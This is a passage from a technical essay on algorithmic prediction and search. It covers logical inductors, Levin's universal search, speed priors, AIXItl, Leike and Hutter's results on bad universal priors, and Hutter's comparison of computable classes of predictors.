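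With many statements, the firm's orders for one can depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. The rule turns each list of prices into another list continuously, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't profit in any world.

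The theorem doesn't show how to find the list, so the program tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever world is actual. However many days pass, these gains add up to less than $1.

A limit on each trader's gains now follows. The firm gains less than $1 in total, and all the other copies together lose it at most $2. So the copy of trader k with budget b contributes less than $3 to the firm. Its own gain, before multiplication by 2^−(k+b), is therefore less than

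3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

Trader 10 with a budget of $1 can never gain more than $6,144. If some trader exploited the market, its losses would stay within some budget b, so its copy with that budget would make the same trades from day k onwards. The copy's gains would then have no limit, which contradicts the bound, so the market is a logical inductor.

This is essentially the proof of the regret bound for mixtures, with money in place of probabilities. The firm's total is at least any single trader's weighted gain minus $2, just as a mixture's probability for a sequence is at least any single member's weighted contribution. The logarithm of the trader's limit, about k + b + 1.6 bits, corresponds to the penalty −log₂ w.

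### A theorem from one trader

Most results about logical inductors have the same kind of proof. One assumes that the prices lack some desirable property, describes a fast trader that would then gain without limit, and concludes that the prices must have it.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms are too weak to prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on input n proves the statement φₙ, "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2", but may take far longer than n days. Writing φₙ down is quick, however. The price of φₙ on day n therefore tends to $1 by the *provability induction* theorem, which applies whenever a fast program writes down the statements and each one has a proof.

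The proof uses a trader that buys φₙ whenever its price on day n is below 95 cents. Its order shrinks to zero as the price approaches 95 cents, which keeps the strategy continuous. The trader never holds more than one share in total of statements not yet proved, so it never risks more than 95 cents. Every share is eventually worth $1, for a gain of at least 5 cents. If the price were well below 95 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would gain without limit. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

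The trader also has to be fast, but checking whether a statement now has a proof may be slow. It therefore runs each check for only as many steps as the current day's allowance permits and treats the statement as unproved if the check doesn't finish. It may detect a proof late, but it always detects it eventually.

If the trader is number 20 on the list and has a budget of $1, the construction limits its gains to about $6.3 million, so it can buy at most about 126 million shares. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy and that cleverer ones would profit faster. For example, a trader that stakes half its money on each statement, and waits for the proof before buying again, increases its wealth by about 2.6% each time. If it were also number 20, it would reach the same limit on gains after roughly 600 purchases.

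Neither number determines when the mispricing ends. If the first proof takes a billion days, these traders may have to wait that long before they can buy again, and the prices can be wrong in the meantime without anyone's profit growing.

Similar arguments show that a logical inductor's prices converge, and that in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" tends to 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that other writers have wanted from reasoning about mathematics, and prove that logical inductors have versions of twelve. No computable method could have all seventeen. For example, one property is that belief in a true generalisation should approach certainty as one checks all its instances, and no computable method can have this property if its probabilities also obey the laws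 of probability in the limit.

### Traders that know only part of the answer

A member of a mixture has to forecast everything, while a trader can bet on the one thing it can predict and ignore the rest. It can even profit without predicting which statements are true. If the prices of a statement and its negation add up to 80 cents, it can buy both and gain 20 cents.

This matters even for ordinary sequences of bits. Take a sequence in which every second bit is a 1, and a mixture of two predictors, F and G. F gives probability 1 to a 1 in every second place and 1/2 to each value of the other bits. G gives probability 1 to the correct value of each of the other bits, but only 0.6 to a 1 in every second place. F loses 1 bit per pair and G loses about 0.74, so the mixture's weight shifts to G. The mixture's forecast for every second bit therefore tends to 0.6, even though F predicts those bits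 perfectly. The regret bound still holds, because the mixture's total loss is lower than F's.

In a market, F would become a trader that buys "the next bit is a 1" before every second bit and places no other orders. At a price of 60 cents it would gain 40 cents every time, so the price could not stay at 60 cents. The rescaled version of M also learns patterns of this kind, as Lattimore and colleagues proved, but this depends on which programs are in its pool. A market learns them because of how it combines its traders, as long as one of them trades on the pattern.

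Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of learning, applied this idea to forecasting in general. She considers *incomplete models*, which restrict the probabilities of future observations without fixing them all. For example, "every second bit is a 1" leaves the other bits unrestricted. Formally, an incomplete model is the set of all probability measures that fit such a description. Her method sets forecasts so that no gambler on a given list can win without limit by betting against them. If the true source satisfies any incomplete model on a countable list, the forecasts converge to that model in a suitably weak sense, even if no model on the list describes the source completely.

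### A smaller pool and a slower method

Polynomial-time traders are only a small part of the set of all programs, but restricting the pool to them makes the method computable. The calculation of each day's prices finishes, whereas M's forecasts are only limit-computable.

The method must still be slower than its rivals, for the same reason as in Putnam's argument. For each day n, logicians can construct a statement χₙ that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If a program could calculate a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time, a trader could calculate the price of χₙ itself. It would then place a fixed order to buy one share if it found that the price was below 50 cents, or a fixed order to sell one if not. A fixed order doesn't vary with the market's prices, so it satisfies the continuity requirement. The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time. By waiting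 for each statement to be settled before betting on another, it would limit its risk and exploit the market. So no logical inductor runs in polynomial time, and for any trader in the pool, the market takes longer than the trader on infinitely many days.

Traders in the pool can see the price of χₙ, but their trades must vary continuously with it, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents so closely that no fast trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on. The market's log loss on these statements is about as high as it would be from guessing. As with Putnam's sequence, only rivals outside the pool could profit.

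Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for their algorithm's running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractions. Elsewhere they refer to its "abysmal runtime". The search for prices makes the algorithm slow even in a small case. If the firm trades only 20 statements and the program tries prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists of prices. For each list, the program may have to check the firm's profit under a million combinations of true and false, and whole cents may not be fine enough.

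The same construction works with time limits other than polynomial time. Limiting traders to linear time, for example, gives a weaker guarantee but takes less computation. A follow-up post, *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary". It shows that if you take a polynomial-time logical inductor and read its prices only on certain days, spaced further and further apart, you get a logical inductor that exponential-time traders can't exploit either. This works because each day in the new market corresponds to a much later day in the original one, when traders are allowed more time.

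One can add to the language a series of symbols that the axioms do not constrain, and read them as the bits of an unknown sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices, read as probabilities for sequences, dominate M and are not dominated by it. Fast traders can achieve this because they can spread a slow calculation over many days, and how long it takes does not affect the limit. But the limiting prices are uncomputable, and a market that runs for any finite time only approximates them.

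Nor can any program say in general how good the approximation is. Suppose there were a program that took any theorem and any margin and named a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. Another program could then decide whether an arbitrary statement is a theorem:

1. Search for a proof of the statement.
2. At the same time, search for a margin and a day, later than the one named for that margin, on which the price is still too low.
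3. Stop when either search succeeds.

If the statement is a theorem, only the first search can succeed, and it eventually does. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which statements are theorems of Peano arithmetic, so the dates can't be computable.

### Can a guarantee without dates mean anything?

In an online debate about the paper, one critic argued that the logical induction criterion is too weak to pick out good methods. It rules out unlimited gains by a trader but doesn't limit how long the prices can take to stop those gains. At any date, almost all traders have yet to join the firm. Each property of the prices eventually holds, but there may be no date by which even most of them hold.

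To make this point, the critic imagined stopping the list at trader N, so that nobody joins after day N. All the general theorems then lose their proofs, because each covers infinitely many patterns and needs infinitely many traders. Yet if N is large enough, nobody now alive will ever see a different price. With one new trader a day and N = 36,500, for example, the prices are identical for the first century. The critic concluded that the infinite list, though necessary for the theorems, does not make the method useful, and that any practical success would have to come from the order of the list.

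He compared the construction to solving an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order. This search eventually gets as close as one likes to a solution. Newton's method also does so under suitable conditions, but unlike the search, it uses information about the equation to get steadily closer.

Kosoy replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results, and that this one shows that a certain goal can be reached at all. Trying every fraction obviously works for the equations, but showing that a logical inductor exists took real effort. She also rejected the conclusion about stopping at trader N, because the guarantee would still hold against the first N traders. If they include the trader that bets on some sequence of theorems at prices below 95 cents, the price will still end up at 95 cents or above.

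She seems to be right. The limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars stays the same for every trader up to N, because removing the later ones doesn't increase the firm's possible losses. But the guarantee no longer covers patterns that only later traders can detect. The critic is right that nobody would notice the difference before day N, but whatever patterns the prices reflect by then are still due to the first N traders.

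The critic's objection is stronger when applied to the criterion itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. So a market could price every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", at zero for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days and still meet the criterion. We therefore can't infer anything about a method's prices on any date we could name just from knowing that it is a logical inductor. We can infer something from the limit on each trader's gains, but that limit comes from the particular algorithm and doesn't follow from the criterion.

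Kosoy also argued that no theory of this kind could guarantee the same speed for every pattern. If two hypotheses agree for the first million observations, nothing can distinguish them before then. In Bayesian reasoning, too, the speed of learning depends on the starting weight of the correct hypothesis. Another participant gave a reason specific to markets. A trader's program can contain any list of facts looked up in advance. However long the market has been running, it will still price some true statements at a thousandth of a cent, and a trader that happens to contain one of them can multiply its money by 100,000. No single limit can therefore cover all traders. The most one can ask for is a limit that depends on the trader, which the algorithm provides. He added that a single fast trader can check many things at once, such as a growing number of logical relationships among statements,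 so even a short list of traders could achieve a lot.

This answers the demand for a uniform guarantee, but it makes the order of the list more important, since the order determines how much each trader can gain. The critic pointed to a statistical method that considers simple classes of models before more complex ones. Its error bound depends on how complex each class is, so the order affects the bound. By contrast, the traders in the paper can come in any order, including one that starts with a billion useless ones. Kosoy answered that the statistical method's order also reflects a prior belief. Fitting curves in order of complexity works well because most relationships in the real world are fairly smooth. One could likewise list traders in order of program length, on the grounds that simple patterns matter more often.

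Even with the list sorted by length, a 500-bit trader would be at about position 2⁵⁰⁰ and would join the firm on about day 2⁵⁰⁰. Its weight would be about 2^(−2⁵⁰⁰), because the weights halve with each position. The weights therefore have to change too, and Kosoy suggested giving a trader of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, as in M. The limit on its gains is then about 3 × 2^(ℓ+b) dollars. For a 500-bit trader that keeps reinvesting its winnings, this corresponds to roughly 500 doublings of its money, much like the 500-bit penalty in M's regret bound.

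Ordering traders by length puts a sensible limit on how much a simple trader can gain, but the date of entry remains a problem. To have every 500-bit trader in the firm by day 500, the program would have to run about 10¹⁵⁰ traders on that day. It could admit them more slowly, but then most short programs would again have to wait for an enormous number of days. Kosoy also said that she didn't know whether different universal machines would lead to similar markets. For M, changing the machine makes at most a constant difference, but the traders here have time limits, and translating a program from one machine to another can change how long it takes to run.

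The missing dates matter less in forecasting, which interested Kosoy more than logic, because each outcome arrives soon after the bet. A trader with a good method can reinvest at once, so a limit on its total gains also limits how often the forecasts can be badly wrong when it bets, much as in the mixture's regret bound. In mathematics, the trader may have to wait for a proof, and no program can calculate how long. Putting the traders in a better order can't solve this problem, because the proof that the dates are uncomputable applies to every logical inductor, whatever its list of traders.

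## Universal search and AIXItl: the cost of running every program

A logical inductor adds its traders one at a time, so most short programs have no influence until an enormous number of days have passed. The alternative is to run all the short programs from the start, which takes more computing time. In 1973 Levin worked out how much time this takes for problems whose answers are easy to check.

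### Levin's universal search

Finding two large primes whose product is a given 600-digit number may be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying. Levin's *universal search* runs every program on the problem and checks whatever comes out. In phase k of the search, each program of length l ≤ k gets 2^(k−l) steps, which must cover both running the program and checking its answer. A 3-bit program gets 1 step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10, while a 10-bit program gets its first step in phase 10. The search stops at the first answer that passes the check.

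Suppose that some program of l bits finds a right answer and checks it in t steps.

1. As with M, no program is the beginning of another, so the fractions 2^−l add up to at most 1. Phase k therefore takes at most 2^k steps.
2. The program succeeds, at the latest, in the first phase k with 2^(k−l) ≥ t. The phase before was too short for it, so 2^(k−1−l) < t, which means that 2^k < 2·2^l·t.
3. Phases 1 to k together take fewer than 2^(k+1) steps, which is less than 4·2^l·t.

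*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version of universal search without phases. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length l a fraction 2^−l of the time, which reduces the slowdown factor from 4·2^l to 2^l.

The factor depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. If a 500-bit program factors n-digit numbers in n³ steps, universal search factors them in at most 4·2^500·n³ steps, even if nobody ever finds that program. If we ignore constant factors, as computer scientists usually do, universal search is already as fast as any factoring program can be.

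Universal search is itself a program that solves the problem, so it belongs to the pool of programs that it matches. Putnam's argument rules this out for prediction but not here, because universal search can check answers and discard wrong ones, losing only time, while a predictor can't check a forecast before announcing it. Hutter uses this membership to compare universal search with a cruder scheme, which gives the first program on a list every second step, the second program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. This slows program number k by a factor of about 2^k. Because universal search is somewhere on that list, the cruder scheme is at most a constant factor slower than universal search.

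The problem is the size of the constants. For l = 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, the factor 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second would need some 40,000 years for that many steps, even if the program itself needs only one. For a ten-kilobyte program like the weather forecaster's, the factor has about 24,000 digits.

M's regret bound uses the same fraction, 2^−l, but its penalty relative to a 100-bit predictor is only about 100 bits because log loss takes the logarithm of the fraction. Running time in search is inversely proportional to the fraction itself, so an extra bit of program length doubles the running time but adds only one bit to the prediction penalty.

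Universal search can also be compared with trying every possible answer, which takes about 2^n checks for answers of n bits. Its bound is lower only if l + log₂ t is smaller than n. This can happen when the answer is long but has a short description. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) reports an experiment of this kind, in which a time-limited search found the connection strengths of a small artificial neural network from a few training examples. The network then did extremely well on new cases in several toy problems.

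### A search through proofs

Universal search is of little use if checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers), where, as far as he knew, verifying the product takes about as long as computing it. Universal search is also of little use for yes-or-no questions, because a bare "no" contains nothing to check.

Hutter replaces the check of each answer with a single proof that a program is always right. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as searching the space of proofs instead of the space of programs. His algorithm starts from any slow program that solves the problem and does three things in parallel:

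1. It spends 10% of its time listing proofs in a formal system. Some proofs show that a program p always gives the same output as the slow program, and that p takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x. The algorithm puts each such p on a list, together with its time limit t_p.
2. It spends another 10% calculating the time limits on the list for the input at hand, to find the lowest.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit so far. It does this for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching to a better program whenever one has turned up.

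For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5·t_p(x) + d·(time to calculate t_p(x)) + c.

The multiplier on the running time has shrunk from 2^l to 5. The exponential factors are now in d and c, which depend on p but not on x. Hutter calculates d as 40·2^(l + m), where m is the length in bits of the program for the time limit, and c as 40·2^(L+1) times a multiple of L², where L is the length of the proof.

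The textbook method multiplies two n × n matrices in about 2n³ steps. If an undiscovered method needed only a multiple of n² log n steps, and someone could prove this, Hutter's algorithm would take about five times as long as that method, plus terms that hardly grow with n. But if the proof has 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, the constant c is around 10³⁰⁹ steps. The matrices would need more than 10¹⁰² rows before the number of steps saved exceeded c. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning against ignoring them. Someone who uses the algorithm repeatedly has to run these c steps only once, since the list of proofs doesn't depend on the input, but running them even once is infeasible.

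The guarantee also covers fewer programs than universal search does, because each must have a proof of correctness and a provable time limit. If the limit takes as long to calculate as the program takes to run, the second term is as bad as Levin's factor. In the 1960s Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for each program that solves them there is a much faster one. The restriction to proofs lets Hutter's algorithm avoid this problem by ignoring programs that nobody could prove correct.

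The algorithm also excludes itself from its pool of programs, because the formal system can't prove it correct, as the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. Such a proof would establish that the system never proves a falsehood about programs, and is therefore consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The mixture over all computable predictors also lies outside its own pool.

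### Priors that charge for running time

A forecaster has neither a way to check an answer nor a specification of the right one, so neither search applies directly to prediction. One can still approximate M from below by running every program of up to N bits for N steps. There are about 2^(N+1) such programs, so this takes about N·2^(N+1) steps. For N = 100, that is about 2.5 × 10³² steps, which would take about eight million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. Each program would run for at most 100 steps, which is barely enough to print 100 symbols.

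The commenter gjm proposed this truncation in reply to *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), and noted that it gives no limit on the error, since a short program that has printed nothing so far may still matter later. He also compared it unfavourably with Claude Shannon's plan for a chess program, which can still play, though badly, when it looks only a few moves ahead. He argued that a version of M small enough to run would do nothing useful. Another reader objected that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where people look up number patterns, works like an abridged M and is very useful. The encyclopedia is useful, but people chose its entries for their interest, so its success supports using a well-chosen small pool more than it supports truncating the pool of all programs.

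Gjm suggested that error limits would be possible if slow programs counted for less. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, had already proposed a predictor of this kind, complaining that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A *speed prior* adds up contributions from programs as M does, but reduces the contribution of a program that takes long to print the data. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study Schmidhuber's version and a simpler one of their own,

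S(x) = Σ 2^−l(p) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs one bit, the same as lengthening the program by one bit. The total, l + log₂ t, also determines the phase in which universal search reaches a program.

As with mixtures, the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the total loss on x is at most l + log₂ t for any program of length l that prints x in t steps. For a 500-bit program that prints n symbols in n² steps, this bound is 540 bits after a million symbols, compared with 500 bits plus a constant for M. If the program needs 2^n steps, the bound is 500 + n bits, which is no better than guessing. For any program whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, the bound per symbol still shrinks to zero.

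Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for data that are partly random, if a program can calculate the true probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. They score each guess with a loss between 0 and 1. If L is the expected total loss of someone who knows the true probabilities, the predictor's expected total loss exceeds L by at most 2D + 2√(LD), where D grows only like log n. For M, D stays below a constant. For example, if D is 40 and someone who knows the probabilities makes 500,000 mistakes on average in a million guesses, the predictor makes at most about 9,000 more on average.

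Schmidhuber's original version in effect penalizes length twice, since a program contributes about 2^−2l / t. For a fixed pattern this matters little, because a 500-bit program adds roughly another 500 bits to the loss bound once. For random data the penalty may be severe. A program that prints n coin tosses generally has to contain them, so it is about n bits long and the bound on the loss becomes about 2n bits, whereas guessing at even odds loses n bits. Filan and colleagues could not prove that Schmidhuber's version predicts random sources well, and they suspect that it doesn't.

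However, the double penalty makes Schmidhuber's version much faster to compute. After k phases of running all programs, as in universal search, the programs not yet counted can add at most about 2^−k to Schmidhuber's sum, but they may add as much as 2/(k + 1) to the simpler one. For a sequence of n symbols, Schmidhuber's version therefore needs at most about 2n phases, while the bound for the simpler version is more than 2^n phases. Each phase takes at least twice as long as the one before. For 100 symbols, the bound for Schmidhuber's version is about 200 phases, which take over 10⁶² steps in total. For the simpler version, the bound for just ten symbols is more than 2,000 phases, the last of which takes over 2^2000 steps.

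Both versions are computable, unlike M, but Filan and colleagues show that neither is computable in polynomial time. If one were, its diagonal sequence, which is built to make the predictor wrong every time, would be too. Yet the predictor would be guaranteed to make only about log n mistakes on that sequence. When a fast program generates the data, Schmidhuber's version can run in polynomial time, but the constant includes a factor of 2^(2l), about 10⁶⁰ for a 100-bit program.

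In 1989, Vladimir Vovk obtained a polynomial-time predictor by fixing the limits in advance. His pool holds methods that stay within a chosen polynomial number of steps and read only a logarithmic number of program bits. If the limit after n symbols is 10 log₂ n bits, a 100-bit program comes within reach after 1,024 symbols. By then there are 2^100 programs to run. That number equals n¹⁰, so it is polynomial in the number of symbols but still exponential in program length.

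Schmidhuber defended the speed prior by imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes with limited resources, and inferred that quickly computable universes are more likely. He also predicted that apparently random events, such as the decay of neutrons, follow a short, fast algorithm that nobody has yet found, which he admitted runs against mainstream physics. Penalizing running time doesn't require this argument if the prior is used to compare methods of reasoning. A forecaster who can't run a slow program could not have followed its advice, so it matters little if the guarantee against that program is weak.

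### AIXItl and its ratings

Some reasoners act as well as predict. In each cycle, an *agent* chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An *environment* determines the observations and rewards that follow from the actions.

Hutter introduced the agent AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI forecasts the consequences of its actions with a mixture like M, whose members are programs for environments. It takes the action with the highest expected future reward, assuming that it will choose its later actions in the same way. AIXI is uncomputable because the mixture is uncomputable.

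In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter first considers the obvious remedy of mixing only environments with programs of at most l bits that run within t steps, and planning by examining every possible future. With two actions, two possible responses and a horizon of 50 cycles, there are 4⁵⁰, or 2^100, futures. Even then, one could show only that the agent beats others that plan by the same brute force. Hutter points out that a chess player of this kind with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly.

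His better proposal, *AIXItl*, compares policies directly. Each program on its list outputs two things in every cycle: an action and a rating, which is a number meant to estimate the total reward the program would collect if it took control from then on. Nothing stops a bad program from printing a huge rating, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never overrate themselves. Precisely, the rating must never exceed the program's expected future reward under the full mixture, whatever has happened so far. The agent then works as follows:

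1. Go through all texts of L bits, find those that are proofs that some program never overrates itself, and keep these programs.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run each remaining program for up to t steps. If it doesn't finish, set its rating to zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, observe the result, and repeat.

AIXItl's setup takes about L²·2^L steps, where L is the maximum proof length in bits. Each cycle then takes about t·2^l steps, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time limit for each program. For l = 100 and t = one million, a single cycle takes 40 billion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly three times the age of the universe. For L = 1,000, the setup takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

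Hutter's theorem covers every program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most L bits that it never rates itself above its true expected reward. In every cycle, whatever has happened before, AIXItl acts on a rating at least as high as the one any of these programs gives itself. The theorem does not compare the rewards that AIXItl and these programs earn.

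The difference can be large. For example, program A would collect a reward of 1 in each of ten cycles, but it rates itself 10 in the first cycle and 0 from then on. Program B would collect a reward of 1 in the last cycle only, and always rates itself 1. Neither ever overrates itself. AIXItl follows A for one cycle and then switches to B, so it collects 2 where A alone would have collected 10. If the limits are large enough, the list will probably also include a program that acts like A and rates itself accurately, which solves the problem. Hutter expects AIXItl to approach AIXI as all three limits grow, but for fixed limits the theorem doesn't rule out such losses.

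Hutter acknowledges other gaps. A program may choose well but lack the time to justify its choices with high ratings, or the proof that it never overrates itself may be too long or not exist. Programs also have to take over from one another partway through a plan, and he observes that chess players find it hard to continue someone else's game.

### Why good forecasts don't guarantee reward

Suppose that an agent's first action is to go through a left or a right door, and that it can never go back. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the right door to 0. In another world, the rewards are swapped. Let the pool contain just two policies, "go left" and "go right". Whatever the agent does, even if it tosses a coin, its expected reward in one of the two worlds is at most half that of the better policy, so its regret grows by at least half a point per cycle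 for ever. By contrast, an equal mixture of two predictors has a total log loss at most one bit greater than that of the better predictor. More computation would not help the agent, because it has no evidence about which world it is in when it chooses.

Even without irreversible actions, an agent sees only the results of what it does, whereas a predictor can calculate after each symbol what every member of its pool would have lost. For example, an agent that always plays the same slot machine never learns what the one beside it pays. AIXI's forecasts satisfy the mixture's regret bound for the observations it receives, and its estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it never takes need not improve. Suwandi notes the same problem in trained approximations of such mixtures, where a planner may favour an untried action because the model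 overestimates its reward.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can turn out. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, the paper defines a "dogmatic" environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. It then builds a new mixture with weight 1/2 on the dogmatic environment and 1/20 on the usual mixture. The new mixture still contains every environment in the usual one.

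While the agent follows the policy, the two components make identical forecasts, so no observation can shift weight between them, and the dogmatic environment keeps its share of 10/11. Rewards are scaled so that 1 means full reward forever, so departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. As long as the policy's expected reward under the usual mixture is more than 0.1, AIXI does nothing and never learns that it could safely have done something else.

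For a predictor, the same change would be trivial. The new mixture contains the usual one with weight 1/20, so its total loss is never more than 4.3 bits higher. For an agent it can determine every action. Leike and Hutter's example is a task in which the agent earns 1 for each symbol it guesses correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third symbol right, AIXI follows it and does worse than a coin. (An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes, since no threat about the future affects it.)

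AIXI therefore has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. Changing the universal machine makes M worse by only a constant number of bits, but it can turn AIXI from the best agent into nearly the worst. Leike and Hutter show this using Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average reward over all environments, weighted as in AIXI's mixture. An AIXI with the wrong machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and for some choices of weights an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. They also construct a mixture under which all actions look equally good to an agent with a limited lifetime. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a mixture that stops AIXItl from acting at all.

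Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The machine for the mixture that makes all actions look equal has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime in cycles, which is a good reason to reject it. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine wouldn't clearly exclude the dogmatic machine, because its construction adds little more than a description of the policy. The requirement would also leave open which machine is standard.

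Hutter had proved earlier that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival dominated some policy. The two would have to choose different actions after some history. But there is an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate. This environment is computable even if neither policy is, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action.

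Under log loss, no predictor dominates another in this sense either, but the constant regret bound still holds. The two-door example shows why agents have no similar bound for the class of all computable environments. AIXI can do better in narrower classes. A Bayesian agent of this type approaches the best possible reward if it can always get back to any situation and gradually looks further ahead.

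Extra exploration partly solves this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls an earlier conjecture that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment. The conjecture is false for some choices of weights, and the paper recommends adding exploration, for example by *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Tor Lattimore had already designed an exploring agent whose average shortfall from the optimum tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever universal machine is used. But this optimum is only the best the agent can still achieve from its current situation. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can therefore meet the standard by entering a trap, where rewards stay low forever and the best remaining policy is easy to find.

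## Whether all programs is the only natural set

Two criteria help compare the set of all programs with its alternatives. The first is whether the pool includes every method that a person could reasonably use, because a universal predictor is guaranteed to match only the methods in its pool. The second is whether the pool has a universal member, meaning a method in the pool that stays within a constant of all the others. Without one, only a method outside the pool can match all of it, and that method may not be usable.

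Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, doubts that it matters for its own sake whether the mixture belongs to the pool. For prediction, he thinks it is enough that the mixture is computable in some sense, even a weak one such as limit-computability. Most pools that fail his test also fail the stricter test of membership, but the difference matters at the end of the comparison.

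### Pools that are too large

The largest pool contains every conceivable method. For each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, it includes a method that assigns probability 1 to that sequence. There are uncountably many of these methods, and as with the coins of every bias, a predictor can have bounded regret against only countably many of them.

Every countable pool of predictors has a mixture that dominates it, so one could restrict the pool only as much as countability requires. For example, the pool could hold every predictor definable in the language of arithmetic. It would then include a predictor that is certain of the digits of Ω, which no program can print, and so it would cover Bob's hypothesis about the signal from space. But the mixture over this pool cannot itself be defined in arithmetic. If it could, Putnam's diagonal sequence against it could be too, and the pool would include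 a predictor certain of that sequence, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which sorts the definitions in this language by how many times "for all" and "there is" alternate in them. The limit-computable predictors are near the bottom of this hierarchy.

### Hutter's table

Hutter compared seven classes of probability assignments and asked, for each pair, whether some member of one class dominates every member of the other. All 49 answers follow from four theorems. Many of the answers are the same, so they fit in a smaller table. Each row is a class the predictor may come from, and each column is a class it must dominate. "Computable" and the other terms refer here to the probabilities of whole sequences.

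| | All computable | All semi-computable | All limit-computable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computable predictor | No | No | No |
| A semi-computable predictor | Yes | Yes | No |
| A limit-computable predictor | Yes | Yes | No |

A pool has a universal member if the entry where its row and column meet is "yes", which happens only for the semi-computable pool.

The "no" in the top left corner is Putnam's result. Hutter also proves it for a simpler task, a single guess at a whole number. Let P be any computable assignment of probabilities to 1, 2, 3 and so on.

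1. Cut the numbers into blocks: 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 to 7, and so on, so that block n contains 2^(n−1) numbers.
2. In each block, find the number to which P gives the least probability. The probabilities in the block add up to at most 1, so this number gets at most 1/2^(n−1).
3. Let a rival Q give that number a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)) and all other numbers in the block nothing. Over all blocks, Q's probabilities add up to 1.

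In block 20, Q gives the chosen number at least 1,248 times as much probability as P does, and in block 30 more than 577,000 times as much. The ratio has no limit, so P does not dominate Q. Yet Q is computable, because a program can find the least likely number in each block. (This needs probabilities that are exact fractions. Hutter replaces any other computable assignment with one that uses fractions and differs from it by a factor of at most 3.)

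The "no" in the bottom right corner follows, as before, by giving the programs for P and Q an oracle for the halting problem.

Among Hutter's classes, the semi-computable semimeasures are the largest that a limit-computable predictor can dominate, and he thinks this makes them special. However, he adds that there is no largest such set overall. For any limit-computable predictor ρ, there is another limit-computable predictor ν that it fails to dominate. The average of ρ and ν is also limit-computable, and it dominates ν as well as everything that ρ dominates. The same step can then be applied to the average, so the dominated set can always be made larger.

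### Programs that may correct their output

Adding one rival at a time gives a rather arbitrary pool, and Hutter asks whether larger natural sets exist. He names one that Schmidhuber describes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*.

The monotone machines behind M can never erase what they have printed. Schmidhuber allows corrections if the new output doesn't come before the old one in alphabetical order. Such a machine can change 0110 to 0111 or to 10, but not to 0101.

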